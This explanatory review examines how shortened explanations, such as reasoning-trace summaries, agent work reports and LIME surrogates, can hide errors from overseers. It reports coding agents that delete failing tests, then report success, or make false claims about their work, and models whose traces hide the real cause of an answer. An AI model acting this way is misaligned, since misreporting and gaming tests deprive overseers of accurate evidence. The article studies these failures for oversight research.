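# Faithfulness and comprehensibility in shortened AI explanations for overseers

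## The steps between a model's computation and what an overseer reads

In artificial intelligence, an explanation is information about how a model arrived at an output. Many readers of explanations are overseers, which are people or programs that must judge whether a model's output or conduct is acceptable. Examples include a radiologist checking a suggested diagnosis and a developer deciding whether to accept code that an AI agent wrote. Automated overseers, called monitors, are usually language models that read another model's output or reasoning.

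A large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations for every word it produces. Instead of reading these, overseers read something much shorter, such as a simple model that imitates the complex one, a list of the most influential inputs, the text the model wrote while working, or a summary of that text. These shorter versions are easier to use, but any of them may omit evidence of an error.

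Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are programs that write and edit software with little supervision. In one session, a user asked an agent to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent deleted a failing test and noted the deletion in its reasoning, adding that most of the core functionality was intact. Its summary for the user, headed "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick, listed 16 converted tests in the file from which it had deleted the failing one. The figure of 16 may well be right. Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of sessions.

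A missing test matters more than its size suggests because agents now write more code than any developer can review (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026, *SpecBench*), so oversight depends on the automated test suite. Once the agent has deleted the failing test, the suite passes, and the test results give a developer the same false reassurance as the summary. An agent's report is often the main account of the work for both the developer and the next agent to take it up, according to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), and 37.24% of the 435 reports sampled there contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The next agent is not a reliable safeguard. In a benchmark from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), the pass rate of leading models fell from 97% to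 81% when they took over a task in which a weaker model had cheated.

### Faithfulness, comprehensibility and what a summary keeps

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. Comprehensibility is how easily and correctly a given reader can use the explanation, so unlike faithfulness, it depends on the reader. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers define such properties, describes an explanation's complexity as the mental effort needed to use it, and notes that keeping this effort low often conflicts with capturing the model's decision process accurately.

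*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) sets a stricter standard for faithful explanations, with three requirements. The stated steps must be sound reasoning. They must be causally relevant, which one can test by replacing a statement with its negation and checking whether the answer changes. They must also be complete, disclosing the causes that mattered but not every detail of the computation. The soundness requirement is awkward for oversight because an accurate record of a model's bad reasoning would fail it, and overseers want that record.

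Coverage is the share of the source's decision-relevant content that a summary keeps. A one-page summary of a thousand-page log can have full coverage if nothing it leaves out would have affected the decision. An omission is decision-relevant content that the summary leaves out, like the deleted test. A distortion is content in the summary that the source does not support.

Yang and colleagues describe a clear example of distortion. An agent was trying to find out why an application played no sound. An assessment it had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving audio from the others, but nobody had established that this component was the cause. The agent's final report stated as fact that the component produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data". That wording could lead a developer to start replacing the component without testing it first.

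Omissions can also turn into distortions. In another of their sessions, a command filtered a code checker's output to keep only the lines containing "Checked". Those lines showed that the checker had gone through 236 files, but not what it had found. The agent still reported "All clean", and a later check found a formatting error.

A reader cannot count on noticing such gaps from the quality of the prose. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's written reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility, defined as whether a person can follow it, and separately on coverage, defined as whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Reasoning in a foreign language can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The danger for overseers is legible text with missing reasoning. When the researchers deleted paragraphs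 or an important step from good reasoning, coverage dropped but legibility often stayed the same.

### Four tiers of access

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the material an overseer might see into four tiers, from closest to the model's computation to furthest from it. The first is the internal computation, which consists of the activations (the numbers passing through the network) and the causal pathways among them. The second is the raw reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The third is the processed trace, a summarised, filtered or compressed version that a provider releases in place of the raw one. The fourth is the user-facing explanation in an interface or report.

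Producing the raw trace means turning a great many simultaneous operations into a single sequence of sentences. Much has to be left out, sometimes including steps that decided the answer. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which a model working out a triangle's perimeter wrote that the longest side was 16, when it should have been 13, and then used 13 a few lines later. The correction happened somewhere in the network and does not appear in the trace. The trace can also include plausible steps that had little to do with the result.

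A provider that condenses the raw trace is likely to cut hedges, abandoned attempts and self-corrections to make it tidier, but a monitor needs these to judge how confident the model was. Li and colleagues warn that the condensed version may also look more coherent than the original and contain claims the original did not support. In the last step, the writer or system producing the user-facing explanation may have a different aim, such as clarity, compliance with company policy or persuasion. Li and colleagues tested only the internal computation and raw traces, so the losses they list for later steps are a reasoned expectation, though the counts of false claims in agents' reports make it credible.

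Not every agent passes through all four tiers. The one that deleted the test went straight from its raw reasoning to a message for the user, and the message left out the deletion. A report can also leave something out because the agent never looked at it. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reviews with deliberately inserted defects. Agents that overstated how much they had read missed these defects at nearly double the rate of agents that opened all the files.

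### Unfaithful traces and lossy summaries

If a summary contains no sign of the real reason for a model's answer, either the trace never contained that reason or the summary left it out. An overseer who sees only the summary can't tell which happened.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model's trace omitted the real reason for its answer. Researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in several steps that ended at 4, inventing some of the arithmetic. Analysis of the model's internals indicated that the hint had produced the answer and that the written steps had little effect on it. In tests of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Even a perfect summary of such a trace would repeat the invented derivation and give the reader the wrong reason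 for the answer.

The deleted test is the opposite case, since the agent's reasoning recorded the deletion and the summary left it out. This kind of omission is fairly easy to find. Anyone who has both texts can compare them, and can also check the summary against the record of file changes, which does not depend on the agent's honesty. Finding an unfaithful trace takes experiments, such as changing the input to see whether the answer changes, or intervening on the network's activations, and even these give only indirect evidence. Emmons and colleagues argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet fully read a model's internal computation as a reasoning process.

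The right fix therefore depends on which step lost the information. Giving an overseer the full trace restores what a summary left out, but it can't supply a reason the model never wrote down. It also helps to separate claims about actions from claims about motives. An overseer can check the files to see whether an agent deleted a test, but perhaps no text can establish why the agent did it.

### Faithful but hard to monitor, unfaithful but useful

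Monitorability is how well a given monitor can detect a given property from what it is shown. Li and colleagues argue that monitorability and faithfulness each need their own evidence. An accurate trace may be too long, too technical or too badly written for its reader. In their security experiment, a jury of language models failed to beat a trivial baseline at grading analyses of code, even with the reference answer, so the obstacle was the jury's competence, and more faithful traces would not have helped.

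In their other experiment, they told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, which often led it to switch. A monitor then correctly sorted all 22 selected cases into changed and unchanged answers, even though seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model had failed and the traces had not been verified as faithful. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that the traces helped the monitor.

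Imperfect traces are still worth reading because a trace can contain usable evidence even when it misstates or omits the causes of an answer. The invented trigonometry conceals the hint's influence, but a reader who checks the arithmetic will find that it is wrong, which is enough to reject the answer. Likewise, if a model writes that it intends to lie to a user to gain control of their computer, an overseer should act on it whether or not the trace lists everything else that shaped the plan. Finding nothing suspicious is much less informative, because it is reassuring only to the extent that a problem would have shown up in the trace.

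### Whether a reasoning trace is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that chain of thought does not make a model interpretable, at least without further verification. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to make a model interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They worry that people trust a fluent sequence of steps because it looks like a view into the model, while researchers keep finding influences that the steps leave out. In one experiment they cite, researchers arranged example questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. Models began to favour that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the traces never mentioned the arrangement. Barez and colleagues would keep using traces for communication, alongside tests of whether the stated reasons drive the answer.

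The LessWrong essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that any difficult human decision also rests on more factors than anyone could list, some of them unknown to the person deciding, yet we do not usually call that person's explanation false. The essay also objects to a common test in which experimenters alter a model's reasoning and check whether its answer follows. A person forced to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then allowed to finish the sentence about the language of Paris, could sensibly answer "French", but the test would count that answer as unfaithful. The essay's main concession is that its author expects models to conceal their reasoning where training pushes them to.

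Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, put the reply to an experimental test. They first reproduced the troubling result. In cases where a hint had switched a small model's answer, at least 80% of traces failed to mention the hint. They attribute much of this to incompleteness, the unavoidable compression of a distributed computation into a narrative. If a trace leaves out the hint merely because it is selective, they reason, then other attempts at the same question should sometimes include it. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. For a question with n traces that end in the hinted answer, of which c mention the hint, it is

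faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model's score came close to 0.9 at k = 16, though the other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint sat in the question's metadata or in a visual mark beside the answer, more attempts made little difference, so for those hints the explanation from incompleteness gets little support. They also found that a hint can act through a trace that never names it, by changing what the trace argues.

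This is a reason not to call a trace false just because it omits something. It is less useful to an overseer, who normally reads only one trace. If 16 of 128 traces mention the hint, the formula gives about 0.90 for k = 16 but 0.125 for k = 1, so even when the score at k = 16 is high, an overseer who reads one trace can miss the hint seven times in eight.

Emmons and colleagues argue that a model needs its written reasoning to succeed on sufficiently hard tasks, so the essential steps should appear there. Five reasoning models scored between 95% and 99% for coverage on such tasks. But the researchers scored only correct answers and did not test models that were trying to evade scrutiny, so the results leave out many of the cases overseers care about most.

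The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues do not ask for a complete transcript of the computation, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful. The comparison with people also supports both sides. A surgeon who recommends an operation need not mention the journal article that first interested them in the technique, but patients would be right to fault the surgeon for not disclosing a payment from the implant's manufacturer.

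The article and the payment differ in how the listener uses the explanation. Subhash and colleagues similarly contrast a loan applicant with a scientist looking for discoveries. The applicant needs every listed factor to be one that would really change the decision, while the scientist can weed out false leads but cannot recover a true one that the explanation left out. An overseer searching for errors has the scientist's reason to fear omissions and often has no more time than the applicant. The forum version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* suggests a rough standard when it describes agents that create a false impression of success despite failures "that a user would want to know". A stricter standard is that an omission matters if restoring it could change the overseer's verdict. The deleted test clearly qualifies. But whoever writes the summary has to apply that standard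 beforehand, often without knowing which error the overseer will need to find. This leaves open which omissions matter in a given case, and how anyone could tell from the shortened version.

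## Surrogate models and short feature lists

Before overseers had reasoning traces to read, research on explaining AI dealt mostly with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject". A classifier gives no reasons for its answers, so developers need another way to explain them. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld (2018) describes two options. Developers can use a model simple enough to read, or keep a complex model and fit a simpler one, called a surrogate, to imitate it. A surrogate works differently from the model it imitates, and Weld asks how a user could trust that it does not conceal important details.

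A surrogate's fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model, is a poor guide to whether it reveals the model's errors. Fidelity is the usual way to evaluate surrogates, and it is easy to measure because it only requires running the surrogate and the model on the same inputs.

### The LIME objective

The best-known surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the methods widely used to validate and debug models.

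LIME explains one prediction at a time. For an input x, it chooses the surrogate

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ].

Here f is the model and g is a candidate surrogate from G, a family of readable models such as weighted sums of features. "Argmin" means LIME picks the g that makes the sum in brackets smallest. The two terms trade off against each other, since L falls as g imitates f more closely and Ω rises as g gets more complicated.

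To calculate L for a text classifier, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the document by deleting words at random. It runs the model on each copy and compares the result with the surrogate's:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

In this formula, z is an altered copy and z′ records which words it still contains. The weight π_x(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A disagreement on a copy missing one word therefore counts more than the same disagreement on a copy missing most of its words.

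For a decision tree, the complexity penalty Ω might be the depth of the tree. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and to infinity if it uses more, so no gain in accuracy can justify exceeding K. They used K = 10 in most of their experiments.

A list of ten words can be enough to show that a model is bad. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's lists for it included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

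### What a tighter limit removes

Lowering K removes the features that contribute least to the fit. Suppose a surrogate for a loan model gives a weight of 0.40 to income, 0.30 to existing debt, 0.15 to years in the job and 0.05 to postcode. If the altered copies switch each feature on or off independently with equal odds, dropping a feature of weight w adds w²/4 to the average squared error. Dropping income adds 0.04, while dropping postcode adds about 0.0006. Setting K = 3 therefore removes postcode and barely worsens the fit, but an overseer checking whether the lender discriminates by neighbourhood needs postcode more than the other three features.

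Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten features for any input. LIME's lists also had room for ten features, and they included more than 90% of the ones the models used. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features when its list has room for all of them, but little evidence about how well it works on a model that uses hundreds.

Some model behaviour cannot be expressed by a feature list of any length. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can express that, because the tint covers the whole image. A surrogate can also fail if the model's behaviour is too irregular even close to x. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating how well each surrogate fits and showing users the result.

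That estimate can mislead. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) used LIME to explain a decision tree that identifies which of 12 copyists wrote a passage of a medieval Bible. With the original features, LIME correctly ranked everything the tree had used at the top, yet its R² score, a standard measure of fit, was only 0.13. The researchers then overwrote three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value. The score rose to 0.39, but the explanation got worse. In the case they show, one of the overwritten features was important to the tree's decision, and LIME now got the direction of some evidence wrong.

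### Local and global surrogates

A local surrogate, such as one produced by LIME, describes the model only near one input. A global surrogate imitates the model across all inputs with a single set of rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) note in *How do I fool you?* that local explanations suit someone who reviews every decision, while a global one suits someone who must decide whether to let the model run unsupervised. A global surrogate with only a few rules has to use them for common cases. A local surrogate can capture an exception, but only if someone asks about an input close to it.

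Ribeiro and colleagues tried to give users a global view of a model by showing them a small selection of local explanations. Their method scores each feature by its total weight across all cases, then picks the explanations that together cover the highest-scoring features. This avoids repetition and gives a fair picture of typical behaviour. But a feature that decides only a handful of cases scores low, so users may never see it.

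A surrogate with high average fidelity can also leave out the model's errors. Suppose a model makes 1,000 loan decisions, 40 of them wrong, and a global surrogate agrees with it on 950, for a fidelity of 95%. The 50 disagreements could include all 40 errors. Since there are only two possible decisions, the surrogate would be right in those 40 cases, and someone reading it would see none of the model's errors. The surrogate would be wrong only in the other 10 disagreements, making it 99% accurate when the model is 96% accurate. If an overseer approved the model after studying the surrogate, the lender would use a less accurate system than the one the overseer studied.

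This is the worst case. If the disagreements fell at random, the surrogate would hide about two of the 40 errors, and it might hide none. A fidelity of 95% is compatible with any of these outcomes. If a model errs in a share e of cases and the surrogate disagrees with it in a share d, the surrogate must reproduce the model's errors in at least a share e − d of cases. If d is as large as e, the surrogate may reproduce none of them. More accurate models therefore need more faithful surrogates. For a model with one error in 1,000 decisions, even 99.9% fidelity does not guarantee that the surrogate reproduces the error.

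The number of errors a surrogate hides probably depends on what causes them. A surrogate can easily imitate and show a crude shortcut that the model applies everywhere. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and explanations that highlighted the snow cut the number of students who trusted the classifier from 10 of 27 to 3. Errors caused by an unusual combination of features are harder to show, because a simple surrogate may be unable to represent the combination and is then likely to disagree with the model on those cases.

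The disagreements may also fall mainly on one group. Subhash and colleagues treat this as a separate property of explanations, called homogeneity. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants belong to a minority and all 50 disagreements concern them, the surrogate matches the model for everyone else but for only half of the minority. An overseer would learn more from separate fidelity figures for each group, and for any decisions already known to be wrong, than from the average.

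### Features that are enough for a prediction

Another kind of short explanation lists features that are sufficient for a prediction. A loan applicant might learn that the bank rejected the application because of a low income and a recent default, meaning that it would reject anyone with those two features whatever the rest of the form said. Lists that hold without exception can be very long, so researchers allow some exceptions. A set of features S is sufficient with tolerance δ if

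Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where z is a random input that has the same values as x for every feature in S. A larger δ permits more exceptions and therefore a shorter list.

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025), which uses δ for the guarantee instead of the tolerance, gives a small example. A model has five yes-or-no features with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1. It adds the weights of the features that are present and answers yes if the total is at least 5. The input to explain has features 1, 4 and 5, so the total is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 and the answer is yes.

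| Facts in the explanation | Chance that the answer stays yes | Tolerance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 present, 3 absent, 4 present | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 1 present, 3 absent | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Feature 1 present | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two-fact explanation fails for exactly one combination of the other features. If features 2 and 4 are absent and feature 5 is present, the total is 4 and the answer becomes no. A reader who knows the tolerance knows that exceptions exist but cannot identify them from the list.

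Allowing rare exceptions can make the list much shorter. In another of their examples, a model has 1,000 features, the first with weight 1,000 and the rest with weight 1, and a threshold of 1,250. For an input with every feature present, a list without exceptions needs 251 features. A list that allows exceptions at a rate of one in a million needs only the first feature.

This assumes that every other feature is equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the rest, but real people's features tend to be correlated. If some group of applicants had the first feature but fewer than 250 of the others, the model would reject all of them, even though the one-feature explanation implied that approval was nearly certain. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) addresses this by using a distribution that reflects realistic inputs. The guarantee then depends on how accurate that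 distribution is, and it is hardest to estimate for rare kinds of input.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports smaller reductions in list length from experiments with simple probabilistic classifiers. With a tolerance of 5% and a target of seven features, the lists averaged 5.3 and 5.1 features on two mushroom datasets, around half the length of exact lists.

Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that users care more about the length of a feature list than about a tiny change in its guarantee. A rejected applicant, for example, would hardly mind whether an explanation holds for 95% of similar applicants or for 94.9997%. Allowing such small changes lets them find short lists efficiently for linear models, whereas finding the shortest list is computationally hard even for decision trees. They also prove that a slightly stricter guarantee can sometimes require a far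 longer list, so an organisation that fixes the length of its explanations in advance may be accepting a weaker guarantee than it realises.

Recent work has extended these guarantees, but they still concern averages. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a set of features as globally sufficient if the probability in the formula, averaged over all inputs, is high enough. An average of 95% could mean 100% for nine inputs in ten and 50% for the tenth. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) gives the number of samples that ensures, with high probability, that a linear surrogate's true error near an input is not much above its measured error. This accounts for unrepresentative samples, but the error is still an average over the neighbourhood.

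### Simpler concepts, poorer imitation

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, measured how simplifying an explanation affects how closely it imitates the model. They used concepts such as "bed" and "pillow" to explain an image network that recognises scenes. In the most understandable version, each concept was either present or absent. A middle version used probabilities, and the least understandable used unrestricted numbers. They then measured the distance between the explanation's scores and the network's, where a smaller distance means a closer imitation.

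When the researchers fitted the explanations to the network's full set of scores, the simplest version imitated the network less well than the most complex one in all three tasks. The distances were 4.20 against 0.93 for telling indoor from outdoor scenes, 2.95 against 1.26 for 16 broad categories of scene, and 4.12 against 2.20 for individual scenes such as bedrooms. But the probabilities did worst on indoor and outdoor scenes, at 6.79. When the explanations for those scenes were fitted only to the network's top answer, the unrestricted numbers did worse than the yes-or-no concepts, at 15.08 against 7.13. Simpler versions therefore tended to be less faithful, but not always. The study ranked simplicity by how the concepts were encoded and did not test whether people understood the simpler versions better.

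The versions also named different concepts, which is perhaps the more important finding for overseers. For bedrooms, the simplest version relied most on bed, building and pillow, and the most complex on wardrobe, pitcher and flag. Two versions typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts for a scene. The concepts in the simplest versions tended to be common, large in the picture and easy for the network to learn. A simple explanation here was largely a different account of the same network, although an overseer might assume it was the detailed one with the minor points removed.

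### Faithful imitations that mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani showed how much a surrogate can mislead people even when it imitates a model almost perfectly. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict who would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail stays and failures to appear in court.

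The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. They also built three surrogates for it made of short if-then rules. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
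|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Leaving race and gender out of the explanation lowered its fidelity by less than two percentage points, yet most participants would deploy the model with that explanation, while nearly everyone rejected it when the explanation included them. The researchers had warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning did not prevent this difference. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

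A surrogate can hide a model's use of an objectionable feature because features overlap. Someone's postcode can partly reveal their race, so rules that use the postcode can imitate a model that uses race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate can mislead even with perfect fidelity. If the objectionable feature always has the same value as another feature, the surrogate can use the other one instead and still agree with the model every time.

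In this study the researchers excluded the objectionable features on purpose. Such features could also be left out by accident, since a short list often has room for only one of two overlapping features and the surrogate model fits about equally well with either.

Subhash and colleagues describe a 2021 remedy that adds a third term to LIME's objective. This term penalises an explanation if changing only a protected attribute, such as gender, changes the model's output and the explanation by different amounts. Lakkaraju and Bastani let people question the surrogate, for example by asking how the model treats defendants of different races. After doing so, only one of six participants trusted the model. Both remedies depend on somebody knowing in advance which feature to worry about.

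### Rudin's case for models that need no surrogate

In the 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues for replacing black-box models with ones that people can read directly. She argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would be equivalent to the original model and make it unnecessary. Ribeiro and colleagues had largely conceded this when they wrote that complete faithfulness is often impossible without a complete description of the model. Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or number of arrests.

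A case Weld describes supports both points. Researchers trained a model to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for pairs of features, and models of this type can rival neural networks on such data. Anyone can inspect the 56 terms one at a time. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk for patients with a history of asthma, an effect no doctor would believe, probably because asthma patients in the data had received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model did well on test data, which had the same pattern, but it would have badly underestimated the risk for an asthma patient without that care. A doctor could correct this error by setting the asthma term to zero.

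But a readable model may still be long. Someone has to look through 56 terms to find the one for asthma, and if an overseer asks for only the top ten, the list might leave it out. Lakkaraju and Bastani cite user experiments in which people simulated longer explanations less accurately. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest where the whole model is short enough to check.

Language models are far from that, but a partial version is possible. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) keeps a neural network's internal representation of a text but lets a simple classifier make the final decision. One such classifier finds the training examples most similar to the new text and takes a majority vote of their labels. Because the vote is the decision, showing the examples explains that step faithfully. Accuracy was mostly similar to the original network's. Differences were statistically significant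 in 12% to 27% of comparisons, and some of these favoured the simple classifier.

Even this kind of explanation can mislead when shortened. If nine examples vote five to four that a post is harmful, an explanation that shows only the nearest three might show two votes for "harmless" and one for "harmful". Su and colleagues point out that developers can avoid this by letting only three examples vote, which may reduce accuracy. The explanation also leaves out why the network represents two texts as similar, and that representation could easily be wrong.

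### Idealisation and deception

Philosophers of science point out that many good scientific explanations are false in detail, so a surrogate is not bad just because it is false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, and engineers still rely on it. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) apply similar reasoning to automated decisions. They argue that a practical explanation need not be true, but it must at least approximate the truth, be relevant to the purpose of the question, and let the hearer act in a more informed way.

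The reply refutes the view that any inaccuracy disqualifies an explanation, but it is less useful to an overseer who does not yet know whether the model is sound. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez draw on philosophical work that judges explanations by how easily people grasp them and how widely they apply, as well as by their accuracy. They note that this work assumes the explanations are true, whereas a surrogate may be wrong about the model. Physicists also know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down, such as at high pressure, but a lender who knows only that a surrogate has 95% fidelity does not know which 5% of applicants to check.

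This suggests that one test for telling idealisation from deception is whether the reader knows where the simplification fails. Lakkaraju and Bastani offer another, calling an explanation misleading if the reader's decision about whether to trust the model differs from the correct one. By that definition, a surrogate that drops a hundred harmless details is a fair idealisation, while the bail rules that omit race and gender are deceptive despite their 98.2% fidelity. The definition also covers accidental omissions, since it does not depend on the developer's intent. However, applying it requires already knowing the correct decision. The bail researchers could find this out by showing some participants the model's own rules, but the owner of a large neural network can't do that.

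Meske and colleagues go further in favour of comprehensibility. After interviewing six nursing staff and six AI experts, they propose explanations that answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" Learning that age contributed +0.12 to a recommended dose does little to help a nurse decide whether to follow it, and a clinical rationale written by a language model may help more. They present this as a complement to methods like LIME and acknowledge that keeping such explanations faithful is an open question. This is a serious question for overseers because a language model can often write an equally sensible rationale for the wrong dose.

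## Summaries of reasoning traces and agent logs

Models that reason in writing produce text that overseers can read, which classifiers did not. The text is often very long, and leading providers do not release it, so most overseers work from a summary. Unlike a surrogate model, a summary can be checked against the text it condenses, but outside overseers usually have only the summary.

### Who writes the summary

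In *What Is Reasoning*, Ronacher (2026) explains how software separates a trace from an answer. Developers train the model to write its working, then a marker, then the answer, and the software uses the marker to send the working to a separate channel. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can read that channel. For closed models, Ronacher presumes that a simple second model redacts and summarises the working before users see it. The result is the processed trace in Li and colleagues' tiers.

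A summariser's instructions partly determine what it keeps. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives the full wording of one research prompt for a "very concise and clear" summary of a trace, "highlighting key events and outcomes" in under 250 words. A model could follow this prompt exactly and leave out every doubt in the trace, because doubts are not events or outcomes.

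Developers who build on OpenAI's models can partly control how detailed the reasoning summaries are. The documentation for OpenAI's Ruby library, RubyDoc.info's *OpenAI::Models::Reasoning#summary*, lists three settings: "auto", "concise" and "detailed". It recommends summaries for debugging and for understanding the model's reasoning. None of the settings lets a developer request particular content, such as failed attempts.

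The software that runs an agent logs its tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. At the end of the task, the agent usually writes its own report of what it did. The developer can read the log, but the agent decides what goes into the report.

### What outside overseers receive

OpenAI argued for hiding traces on safety grounds in September 2024, when it introduced its first reasoning models. It said that a hidden trace offers a unique opportunity to monitor a model, if the trace is faithful and legible. Providers also have a commercial motive to hide detailed traces, because competitors could train their own models on them. Another reason to hide a trace is that it may contain a customer's confidential instructions, unpublished safety rules or private information.

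These are reasonable grounds for not publishing traces, but withholding them leaves the best evidence with the company whose model is under scrutiny. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) that displayed summaries are less detailed than the hidden reasoning. An outside auditor who sees only a summary therefore gets an unknown part of the benefit of monitoring the reasoning itself.

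Sometimes the summary is blank. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. They never received the raw trace, and the summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the prompt. OpenAI still billed them for an average of roughly 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (word fragments) of hidden reasoning per case, more than the visible answers contained, so an empty summary did not mean the model had done little reasoning. The researchers decided not to grade the summaries because they saw them as compressed and possibly unfaithful.

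Developers who use coding agents see little of the agents' reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real sessions, most of them with Anthropic's Claude Code. Only 670 included any of the agent's reasoning, and the median passage was 40 characters long, or about seven words.

Full traces may also be getting less informative. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki (2026), in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined two imperfect proxies for monitorability: how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Several of the changes that come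 with building more capable models increased one or the other, and Pachocki expects monitoring through traces to get harder. That would affect the providers' own monitors as well as outsiders.

### Agents' reports compared with their logs

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the logs to find out how much of an agent's work its final report mentions. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls. A language model split each report into separate claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action in the log, using fixed rules where possible and a language model elsewhere. They then calculated

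share left out = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions).

Reports mentioned about one in eleven actions. In another test, a language model read only the report and tried to list the types of action in the log, such as reading, editing or running a command. It recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

The one-in-eleven figure makes the omissions look more serious than they are. Sessions averaged about 65 actions and reports averaged fewer than four claims, so most actions had to go unmentioned. If an agent edits twelve files and reports that it renamed a function throughout the project, the measure counts eleven edits as left out, though the developer has lost very little information. Only 0.3% of the actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder. A report could mention all of these and still leave out more than nine-tenths of the log.

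Reports on sessions that later needed human correction mentioned about the same share of the work as reports on sessions that did not. A developer therefore cannot use a report's level of detail to judge whether a session is likely to need correction.

The researchers also tested whether reports describe the agent's plan instead of its work. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types. To measure how much of the report appears in another sequence X, they used

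C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) / |R|,

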